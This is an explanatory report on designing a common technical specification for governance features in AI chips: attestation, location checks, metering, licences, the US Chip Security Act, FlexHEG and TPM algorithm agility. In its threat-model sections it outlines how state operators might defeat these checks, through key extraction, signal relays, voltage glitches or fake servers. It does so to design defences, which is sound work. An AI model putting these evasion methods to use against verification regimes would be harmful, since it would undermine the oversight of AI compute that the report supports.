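# Common technical specifications for governance features in AI chips

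## What chip governance features are and where they stand

A chip governance feature is a function in an AI chip, or in the firmware that runs it, that lets an outside party verify or limit how someone uses the chip. These chips are accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of AI training and inference, such as the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia and AMD sell and the neural processing units that Huawei makes in China. Governments that restrict exports want these features so that they can find out where accelerators end up. Researchers who work on international agreements about AI want them so that a state can show a rival that it is keeping to a limit, such as one on the size of its training runs, without handing over its models or data.

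Rival states will run accelerators from different makers. A verifier is the party that checks a chip's report and decides whether to accept it. To send every chip the same request and understand the response, a verifier would need a common specification, meaning one published technical document that chipmakers can implement and laboratories can test against. No such specification appears to exist for governance features, although much of the technology underlying them does.

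### How a chip answers a challenge

Suppose an inspectorate in State A wants to know what firmware an accelerator in State B is running. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The approved version has a counter that records how much computing the chip does, and the inspectorate suspects the operator of loading a copy with the counter switched off. The inspectorate cannot look inside the chip, but it can send a message over a network and examine the reply.

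At the factory, the maker stores a secret number, the private key, in a small protected part of the chip, alongside the first code that runs at power-on. Nobody can change this code afterwards. The protected part is called the root of trust because everything else relies on it working correctly. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to this particular chip.

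When the chip starts, code in the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware before letting it run. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits. The same input always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second firmware image with the same hash; for an ideal 256-bit function, guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. The chip records the hash as a measurement. If the firmware then loads more code, it measures that code too, producing a list of measurements m1 to mk.

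The inspectorate sends a challenge containing a random number n that it has never used before. The chip assembles a report R = (identity, m1 … mk, n) and signs it, and the signed report is called an attestation. Only the holder of the private key can compute the digital signature for a given message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The random number is included so that the operator cannot change the firmware and then replay a reply recorded before the change.

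The inspectorate then makes four checks:

1. It follows the certificate chain. The chip's certificate carries a signature from one of the maker's keys, that key has a certificate of its own, and so on up to a root key that the inspectorate has decided in advance to trust.
2. It checks the signature on R against the public key in the chip's certificate.
3. It confirms that the number in R is the n it sent.
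4. It compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes that it expects from approved firmware.

A copy of the firmware without the counter has a different hash. A chip running that copy passes the first three checks, because the chip is genuine and the reply is fresh, but fails the fourth because the firmware is wrong.

Passing all four checks shows only that a chip with a certified key loaded approved code when it started. The inspectorate still can't tell whether the operator later exploited a flaw in that code, or whether somebody extracted the private key and is now using it to answer from a different machine. The inspectorate must also trust whoever signs the certificates and publishes the reference values, which is a problem if that is a company under the other state's control.

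Checking measurements is harder when the chips come from more than one maker. Suppose State B also runs accelerators from a domestic firm, and these return twelve measurements instead of the first model's five, in a different order and with a different hash function. The inspectorate might be able to check the signature but still not know which measurement, if any, covers the code that contains the counter. A common specification therefore has to define what each field means as well as its format.

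### The proposed features

Attestation by itself covers identity and firmware. The governance proposals build further functions on it:

- A location check gives evidence of where a chip is, typically by timing its reply to a server at a known position, since the delay puts an upper limit on the distance.
- A workload certificate is a signed statement about a computation that the chip has run, such as the amount of computing in a training run or the dataset that went into it.
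- Usage metering keeps a running count of the work that a chip does, which a verifier can compare with what the operator declared.
- A licence to operate ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew from time to time.

Much of this list goes back to policy work such as *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report separates "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which enforce a rule. Location checks, workload certificates and metering produce evidence, and people then decide what to do about it. A licence acts on the hardware, which matters a good deal between rivals because whoever issues the keys can stop another state's accelerators by declining to renew the keys.

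CNAS sketched a design that would do both. Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a hardened security module that would stop the chip from operating unless it had valid, current firmware and, where a licence applied, a current licence. Users would therefore have to install the fix for any vulnerability that was found. Later proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" also aim at a platform that can carry different rules over time. For claims about workloads, CNAS relied on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's own operator. This lets the verifier rely on a result without seeing the user's data. CNAS therefore held that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Chinese regulators have said they suspect American chips contain back doors, however, and a design document alone is unlikely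 to change their minds.

CNAS judged in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for governance. Google, for example, remotely checks the chips in its own data centres for signs of compromise. Google has no motive to falsify the results, but an operator subject to governance may have one, and it would own the chip and could tamper with it in a laboratory. CNAS acknowledged that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

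The CNAS report distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and proposed hardening chips in stages. The early stage is tamper evidence, which means that an attempt to open or alter the chip leaves permanent marks. This helps only if somebody occasionally inspects the hardware. Later chip generations would add full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical effort. This estimate excludes the time rival makers would need to agree on a shared design.

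### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to adopting a law that would require AI chip exporters to guard against smuggling, with a location check as one of several permitted methods. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers from diverting advanced AI chips to China and other prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By 11 November, the Senate had added the bill to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

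The House and Senate then had to reconcile their versions. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to be included in the final package, according to unnamed people cited by Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. They described the changes to the bill as minimal. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Passage looks likely, since Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

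The most recent full public version of the legislation is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill, though the wording may still change in detail. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to begin assessing possible "chip security mechanisms" on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. By the same one-year deadline, every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it. If the bill is enacted in December 2026, that deadline would fall in December 2027. Covered products include data-centre AI chips and products that contain them, but not ordinary central processors or network switch chips.

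Huizenga's definition of a mechanism is broad. It covers periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. It also covers periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. A third option is to check a chip's location by ping, a timed exchange with a trusted "landmark" server. The definition also allows any other method the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone astray. An exporter could therefore comply through audits alone, without any new function in the chip.

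"Attestation" means something different in the Act than in technical standards. In the Act, it is a company's formal statement about its inventory, not a statement signed by a chip. The Congressional Budget Office uses the clearer term "legal attestations" in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

Later drafts of the Chip Security Act have loosened some of its obligations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee version and compares its deadlines with those of the 2025 bill. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the mechanisms, while the later drafts give it a year. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under the June version the rule "may include" one. A Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the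 bill in December as requiring chipmakers to track locations and report suspected diversion, which is firmer than the June wording. Only the final text can settle which description is right.

The June text also limits the Secretary's mandate. It does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on operation outside a set area), or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not prohibit these requirements, but Congress would plainly not be asking for a licence to operate. The text does not mention workload certificates or usage metering.

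Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would assess more demanding mechanisms, including methods to prevent tampering. The assessments would cover the mechanisms' effect on chip performance and the likely cost of defeating them at scale. The Secretary could then require enhanced mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment, so the first might arrive about four years after enactment. The Secretary could also waive any requirement after finding, among other conditions, that it places an undue burden on American competitiveness.

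### An export rule without a technical standard

The bill would require the Secretary "to issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms", according to its formal title as the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave it in March. In context, these standards are requirements on exporters. Huizenga's June text contains no message format, cryptographic algorithm or test procedure, and it does not refer to a document that has them. It allows the mechanisms to vary by region and by company. One maker could comply by using its own location software, as Nvidia might with its Fleet Intelligence product, and another by sending auditors. The inspectorate in State A would still lack a common query that it could send to both makers' chips. The budget does not suggest a testing programme either. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to need ten full-time staff and $12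 million over 2026–2031 for writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports.

American officials would also verify accelerators abroad under the Act, but its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and it gives other governments no way to query an American data centre. The June text covers foreign accelerators mainly as competition, which the Secretary must assess every year. An anti-smuggling law doesn't need to be reciprocal, but one-way checking gives a rival state little reason to adopt the result as a shared arrangement.

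Commerce could still choose to use the Act to encourage a common specification. The open-ended fourth category allows the Secretary to accept a mechanism that follows a published standard, and the work on enhancements may also support clearer threat models and shared definitions that help trace products.

In 2024, CNAS recommended a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and wanted NIST to write technical standards and reference implementations that industry could use widely. It argued that only a few countries would need to coordinate, because a small group of allies controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That argument holds only for accelerators from that supply chain. A verification agreement between rivals would also have to cover accelerators that Chinese firms design and manufacture at home.

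No organization, including NIST, appears to have published a common specification for governance features yet. Drafters can draw on general standards for device identity and firmware reports, which the computer industry developed for ordinary security purposes. A governance specification could be a profile, which is a fixed selection of options from those standards, with additions for whatever they lack. How much it has to add depends on which of the proposed functions it covers.

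## Deciding what the specification must cover

A policy aim such as "stop smuggling" is too vague for an engineer to build or test. A drafter must turn it into an exact claim that a verifier could accept or reject, then work out what must be true of the chip for the claim to hold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) matches aims to mechanisms, including a location check to detect smuggling and a licence that the chip uses up as it computes. A specification must go further and identify the primitives, the basic functions that a chip must supply for each mechanism to work.

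### The primitives behind each feature

Every proposed feature relies on a private key unique to the chip, measured firmware and a fresh challenge. Most need something more:

| Feature | Claim the verifier wants to accept | Further primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware report | This chip started with approved firmware | None |
| Location check | This chip is within a given distance of this server | A clock at the server and a limit on the chip's reply time |
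| Workload certificate | This chip ran this program on this data | A protected log and a trusted execution environment |
| Usage metering | This chip has done this many operations since the last check | A counter that survives power loss and never runs backwards |
| Licence to operate | This chip stops when its permission ends | A secure clock or usage counter, a way to throttle the chip, and tamper response |

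Open standards already cover the shared primitives. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, lets a device prove its identity and report measurements in response to a challenge. RATS, an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the roles of the device, the verifier and the party relying on the result (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

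Existing standards for clocks and counters cover only part of what the specification needs. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with an open specification, has a clock and counters that can only go up, but these counters advance when software on the host computer sends a command. No open standard appears to define a counter for the arithmetic an accelerator performs. The drafter would first have to define the unit, including whether an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one and how to count an operation that two chips duplicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interface can access them.

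A protected log works by chaining hashes. The chip keeps a single value L, and for each event e it replaces L with the hash of L and e together. The owner stores the full list of events elsewhere. A verifier who receives the list can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the L that the chip signs. The two will differ if the owner has deleted, edited or reordered an event. TPMs use this method to record a computer's start-up in an open format. No equivalent format exists for training, where an event might be loading a program or a dataset.

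Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have begun to build such records, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In EQTY's approach, keys in the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software present at the start, together with a temporary key that signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the detailed logs can then confirm what ran. But a developer can still run other jobs without certificates, so workload certificates must be combined with metering or some other count of total chip use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". For example, a site with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If certificates account for 7 million, the verifier has to work out whether the other 200,000 would be enough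 for a forbidden training run.

Tamper response means the hardware erases its keys or disables itself when somebody breaks in. The American standard FIPS 140 covers this for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the standard's highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Accelerators give off far more heat than these devices, and no standard appears to cover accelerator enclosures.

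### The location check in numbers

Let t be the time between a landmark server sending a challenge and receiving the chip's reply. The signal covers the distance twice, so the chip can be at most v × t / 2 away, where v is the signal's speed. If t is 8 milliseconds, the limit is 1,200 km for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300,000 km per second) and 800 km for light in optical fibre (about 200,000 km per second).

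The 800 km figure holds only if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Radio travels at almost the vacuum speed, so an owner with a chain of microwave towers could put the chip 1,000 km away and still answer within 8 milliseconds. The 1,200 km limit holds for any signal. Congestion, detours and slow processing all lengthen t, so they can only make the chip look farther away. A prompt reply therefore proves that something holding the key was inside the circle, but a late one doesn't show that the chip is outside, since it may be nearby on a poor connection.

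Even when a chip is where its owner says it is, its reply will often arrive later than the distance alone would explain, because internet traffic meets congestion and takes detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. After some experiments with real landmark timings, IAPS thought that a check based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail correctly located chips in more than half of cases. A verifier could set a looser threshold based on typical internet delays, but an owner could then exploit it with dark fibre, a private line without the usual congestion and detours.

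Closer landmarks solve much of this. IAPS puts Qingdao, in China, about 600 km from Seoul. A landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if it gets a reply in under 4 milliseconds, so a reply in 8 milliseconds is too slow. Even over perfectly straight fibre, a chip in South Korea could reply that fast only if it were less than 400 km from the landmark. Several landmarks also help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a cloud machine in which the timings ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one.

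The chip's own reply time also matters, because each millisecond it takes to compute its answer adds 150 km to the radius of the vacuum-speed circle. If the verifier subtracts a standard allowance for this, an owner whose chip is faster than the allowance could use the spare time to relay the signal to and from a chip somewhere else. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that answer through a mobile network, estimates that a relay adds about 10 microseconds of round-trip time per kilometre of fibre, so one spare millisecond could hide a relay about 100 km long. A specification should cap the reply time and keep slow steps, such as public-key signatures, out of the timed exchange. In *5G CATS* the chip's timed step is a symmetric encryption that takes about 10 microseconds.

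All of these figures give the location of the key, which may not be where the accelerator is. If somebody extracts the private key, a laptop in Seoul can answer the location check while the accelerator runs in Qingdao. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for location checks. A key in a detachable module has the same weakness, because the owner can move the accelerator and leave the module behind. The key must therefore be on the accelerator's own die, or the accelerator must be unable to run without the key. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but these tests don't show how well the method would work across thousands of chips.

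The check also assumes honest landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the timings. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) offers a protocol designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks by reporting the largest uncertainty they could cause. The problem is harder between rival states, because State A needs a nearby landmark to confirm that a chip is at a declared site deep inside State B, and State B could tamper with that landmark.

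Money is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. The method works only when a chip is installed and online, so it cannot track chips during shipping or storage. An IETF draft (2026) defines a format for recording a verifier's conclusion about a device's location, but it leaves the verifier to decide whether the underlying measurement is trustworthy.

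### Who might cheat

A smuggler usually wants to avoid attention and has limited means, but in an agreement between rivals, the owner of the chips may be a state with its own laboratories, unlimited physical access and thousands of chips to practise on. Scher and Thiergart treat such states as the main threat. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch attack, in which the attacker disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks its firmware's signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check pass when it should fail.

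Cheating can also be cruder. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A specification should therefore tie the printed serial number to the chip's key, so an inspector can power up a chip and confirm that the two match.

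Each side also has reason to distrust chips made by the other. If State B buys accelerators from State A, it may suspect a hidden off switch or a channel that leaks its data. If State B uses domestic accelerators, State A may suspect the maker of helping the owner cheat. The maker could certify keys that exist outside any chip, or sign firmware that reports false measurements, and the inspectorate's four checks would all still pass. Stronger cryptography can't fix this, because the maker controls the signatures. The parts that the verifier relies on therefore have to be small and open enough for both sides to examine.

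How much physical protection a chip needs depends on whether it must support claims about past or future use. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for claims about past use, because an owner would have to open many chips to gain much and inspectors would probably notice. If an owner has altered 5% of its chips and inspectors examine 100 at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, provided that they can recognise tampering. Claims about future use require stronger protection. An owner who no longer minds being caught could break the seals and carry on, so the hardware would need to disable itself before the owner could do so. Ansari also favours tamper evidence as the standard for governance hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections.

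### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG for parties that distrust each other in this way. It adds a second, smaller processor, now called the guarantee processor, and seals it in an enclosure with the accelerator. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which checks compliance with the agreed rules on the spot and can send out a signed result without revealing the model or data. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the hardware wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

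The guarantee processor could be open source even if the accelerator is not. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposals recommend existing open designs for a root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also calls for the processor to be standardised. This would make a common specification much easier, because Nvidia and Huawei could each attach a guarantee processor that meets it while keeping their accelerator designs secret.

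A published design does not prove that the factory built it faithfully. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips to compare them with the design, and running the same instructions on guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Two rivals would then have to agree on who makes the third processor, and a single sabotaged processor might still be able to interfere with the accelerator.

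FlexHEG remains at an early stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes its modules as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a prototype that costs less than $5,000 per unit and is not intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimated that makers would need one to four years after starting work to build FlexHEG into all leading designs, and that older accelerators would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. If makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, they could have integrated FlexHEG by then only if the work took a time near the faster end of the estimate, and older accelerators would have stayed useful until at least about the end of 2028.

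Scher and Thiergart also looked at shortening the wait by adding the guarantee processor to existing accelerators, for example by replacing the network card. They thought developers could design and test one such version in under two years. An attacker may find an added part easier to disconnect than one on the accelerator's die, so the faster route is somewhat less secure.

### Separating mechanisms from policy settings

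FlexHEG separates the mechanism from the rules it applies. A common specification could do the same by defining how a chip measures, counts and replies, and leaving each agreement to set its own limits, landmarks and list of approved firmware.

Hardware changes slowly, which is a strong argument for specifying the counting mechanism separately from the limit. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, training would use 256 times as much computing power four years after a limit was fixed in silicon. States may also be able to agree on how to count operations before they agree on how many to allow. Chipmakers could then sell the same chip under several agreements, and laboratories could test its mechanism just once.

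The split has drawbacks. A flexible mechanism needs more code, which gives attackers more to target, and a chip that accepts new rules could also accept hostile ones. Loose settings can also make a requirement meaningless. Two agreements could use the same location check, but one might demand a reply within 4 milliseconds and the other allow 40, which admits any chip within 6,000 km. Some choices that look like policy, such as which operations the counter can detect, have to be made in the hardware design.

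Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip accept an update only if k out of n authorised parties sign it, to guard against hostile rules. If two rivals both had to sign, neither could impose a rule on the other, but either could block a security fix. The proposal also allows for chips that stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. With such chips, withholding a signature would shut down accelerators on both sides. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could go back to a permanently approved firmware version with one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. But that version would stay valid even if somebody later found a serious flaw in it, and security engineers normally block old firmware for this reason.

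The split still seems worth making, with some restrictions. The specification should set outer limits for any setting that changes what a result means. The chip should measure its current settings along with its firmware so that the verifier can see which rules apply. Licences and other controls that can stop a chip belong in a separate, optional part, so that a state could adopt the reporting functions without giving anyone the power to stop its chips.

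### How much of this is feasible

Proposals for verifying AI agreements require more of hardware than current chips can offer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chip, two use external devices such as network taps and power meters, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. For the chip layer, Baker, Kulp and colleagues want openly vetted designs for secure start-up, protected computing and tamper-proofing, and a method for checking a scanned chip against its published design. They think states could eventually build all six layers, but that cheaters could probably get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress.

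Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Software-based location checks need engineering but no fundamental research. On-chip metering, workload attestation and cryptographic proof of training all need research and development, and a system in which several states must approve each training run is speculative. These ratings come from a review of publications, so they reflect what researchers have demonstrated publicly and provide little information about unpublished work at chipmakers.

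External devices could perform some governance functions instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic entering and leaving a whole cluster, so the verifier need not trust the accelerators to report their workloads. A first specification could therefore reasonably cover identity, firmware and timed replies, and leave out workload logs and metering until someone has defined the events and units.

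*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification features on the chip. No chip specification can extend verification to undeclared chips, because those chips will not receive a challenge. The paper cites Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A registry that links each chip's key to an owner and site would at least give inspectors a list to work from.

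Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Scher and Thiergart set aside much of the politics by assuming substantial political will. Ansari considers sovereignty and rates remote disablement as politically speculative because whoever controls it gains leverage over other states. "Technically sufficient" in this literature therefore refers only to the engineering, and politics will probably rule out some designs that would work technically.

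The requirements below would suit a first draft, with the optional ones kept in separate modules.

| Requirement | Status | Existing basis |
|---|---|---|
| A unique private key that cannot leave the accelerator and matches its serial number | Core | SPDM and TPM |
| Measurements of firmware and current policy settings, with a defined meaning for each field | Core | SPDM; the meanings are new |
| An unpredictable challenge in every signed report | Core | SPDM |
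| A timed reply with a published maximum processing time | Core | None; an IETF draft covers only the result |
| Tamper evidence that an inspector can check | Core | FIPS 140, for smaller devices |
| Open designs for every part that the verifier relies on | Core between rivals | OpenTitan and Caliptra |
| Rule updates that need signatures from k of n parties | Core where rules can change | FlexHEG proposals |
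| A counter that never runs backwards, with a defined unit of computing | Optional | TPM counters; no agreed unit |
| A hash-chained log with defined training events | Optional | TPM start-up logs |
| A secure clock, throttling and tamper response for licences | Optional | Partial: TPM clock and FIPS 140 |

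## Letting each state use its own cryptography

Most of the core requirements depend on a hash function and a digital signature, and the drafter has to decide which algorithms to allow. American chipmakers commonly use SHA-256 or SHA-384 for hashing and ECDSA or RSA for signatures. China's national standards are SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. If a specification allowed only one of these sets, one state would have to rely on algorithms that its rival selected.

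The computer industry had the same difficulty with the TPM, which is in most business PCs and servers. China responded to one version of the TPM standard by creating its own module, then rewrote that module to follow the next version.

### Why China built its own module

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, released the first widely used TPM in 2003. According to *History of the TPM*, a chapter of the handbook *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0*, the group chose SHA-1 over the more common MD5 because SHA-1 was the strongest commercial hash function that a small, cheap chip could run. RSA was the only public-key algorithm that a TPM had to support. Version 1.2, which PC makers began installing in 2005, kept SHA-1 and RSA.

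A Chinese company could make a TPM 1.2, but only with foreign algorithms, because the designers had written SHA-1 into the whole architecture. A SHA-1 hash is 20 bytes long, while a hash from China's SM3 algorithm is 32. The designers couldn't simply lengthen the fields, because the chip encrypted each data structure with a 2,048-bit RSA key in a single operation, which limited the whole structure to 256 bytes. Replacing RSA with China's SM2, which uses elliptic curves, would also have required new key formats.

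China set up a trusted computing group in 2006, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The group cited security concerns and wanted technology with "independent intellectual property rights". In December 2007 China issued a specification for what became the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

The early TCM was no more flexible than the TPM. Some of its commands, such as TCM_SM3Start and TCM_SM4Encrypt, were named after specific Chinese algorithms. It also needed separate software, and a program written for one module could not use the other. The mailing list of openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, carries a driver that the chipmaker Nationz wrote for the TCM in 2009.

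### Replacing fixed algorithms with identifiers

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) decided to make the algorithms in its standard replaceable because of a weakness in its hash algorithm, not because of China. In about 2005, cryptographers published the first significant attack on that algorithm, SHA-1, which was a faster way to find two inputs with the same hash. The TCG's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* concluded that the chip was mostly safe, because its designers had usually mixed fresh random values into the data before hashing. It found one corner case, in a command for RSA signatures. But attacks on an algorithm only improve with time, and replacing SHA-1 would have meant rewriting the standard. The TCG therefore started work on TPM 2.0, which would let makers exchange algorithms without changing the rest of the design, a property called algorithm agility.

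In TPM 2.0, a hash value comes with a 16-bit identifier for the algorithm that produced it. A SHA-256 hash is written as 0x000B (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number) followed by 32 bytes, and an SM3 hash as 0x0012 followed by 32 bytes. Because the two hashes have the same length, a verifier could not tell them apart without the identifier. Keys and signatures also have identifiers.

The numbers come from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), which pairs each number with the standard that defines the algorithm. The table gives the 2023 entries, though the group published a newer edition in July 2025. The table also gives the requirements for PCs from the group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025).

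| Algorithm | Use | Identifier | Label in the registry | Draft PC profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Hash | 0x000B | TCG Standard | Mandatory |
| SM3 | Hash | 0x0012 | Assigned | Optional |
| ECDSA | Signature | 0x0018 | TCG Standard | Mandatory |
| SM2 | Signature, encryption, key exchange | 0x001B | Assigned | Optional |
| AES | Block encryption | 0x0006 | TCG Standard | Mandatory |
| SM4 | Block encryption | 0x0013 | Assigned | Optional |

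An algorithm labelled "TCG Standard" is mandatory in at least one TCG specification, while one labelled "Assigned" only has a number. The TCG does not analyse algorithms itself, and a listing is not an endorsement. Rival states could use a registry like this one, because each could get a number for its algorithm without asking anyone else to vouch for it.

Assigning an algorithm a number does not ensure that products support it, however. The PC profile makes all three Chinese algorithms optional. The common software package tpm2-tools accepts SM3, but its manual, *Supported Hash Algorithms*, includes a warning that a particular TPM may lack it. If a governance specification made SM3 optional, some chips would probably lack it too.

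TPM 2.0 also no longer encrypts a structure in a single RSA operation. It encrypts data with a fast symmetric key and uses the public key only to protect that symmetric key, so structures can be longer than 256 bytes.

A TPM stores its measurements in platform configuration registers, which version 2.0 groups into banks, one for each hash algorithm. A TPM can therefore record the same start-up event in both a SHA-256 bank and an SM3 bank. The TPM2_PCR_Allocate command turns banks on or off and leaves unlisted banks unchanged, according to change notes in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019). The PC profile requires at least 24 registers in a bank, so a second bank with 32-byte hashes takes as little as 768 bytes of memory.

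The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) submitted TPM 2.0 to ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, through a procedure for specifications that an industry group has already published. The TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, including China, Russia and the United States. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) attributes the support partly to an open, collaborative drafting process and calls agility the most important feature. Microsoft was not a neutral judge, because it had helped draft the specification and sold products that used the TPM. The vote still shows that rival governments can approve one command set when it leaves room for their own algorithms. It did not oblige any of them to use the standard, and China kept the TCM.

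### One firmware image in two banks

Let f be a firmware image. To keep the example small, f is just the three letters "abc", a usual test input for hash functions. The two measurements are:

- SHA-256(f) = ba7816bf…f20015ad
- SM3(f) = 66c7f0f4…8f4ba8e0

At power-on, one register in each bank holds 32 zero bytes. Call these starting values a0 and b0. The chip updates each register with the same hash chaining as a protected log, an operation called "extend". The sign ‖ joins two values:

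- a1 = SHA-256(a0 ‖ SHA-256(f))
- b1 = SM3(b0 ‖ SM3(f))

If the chip then loads a settings file g, it extends both registers again, so that a2 = SHA-256(a1 ‖ SHA-256(g)) and b2 = SM3(b1 ‖ SM3(g)). An owner who has loaded the wrong firmware can clear the record only by restarting the chip. A separate event log lists the individual measurements in order.

State A's inspectorate checks that the log's SHA-256 entries match its reference values for f and g, recalculates a2 from them, and compares the result with the register value that the chip signed. State B's verifier does the same with SM3 to get b2. Each can do this without running the other's hash function, but then neither can tell whether the other column of the log describes the same firmware, since no formula converts a SHA-256 hash into an SM3 hash. To find out, a verifier must hash the firmware image with both algorithms, which is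 easy once it has the image because both algorithms are public. Two states that approve firmware together should therefore publish its SHA-256 and SM3 reference values in pairs and let each other recompute them.

When a TPM reports its registers, it uses the signing key's hash function to combine the selected values into a single hash, which it then signs. If the key is an SM2 key that works with SM3, State A has to trust SM3 even when it reads only the SHA-256 bank. Separate banks let each state check the measurements with its own hash function, but a state may still have to trust its rival's signature algorithm.

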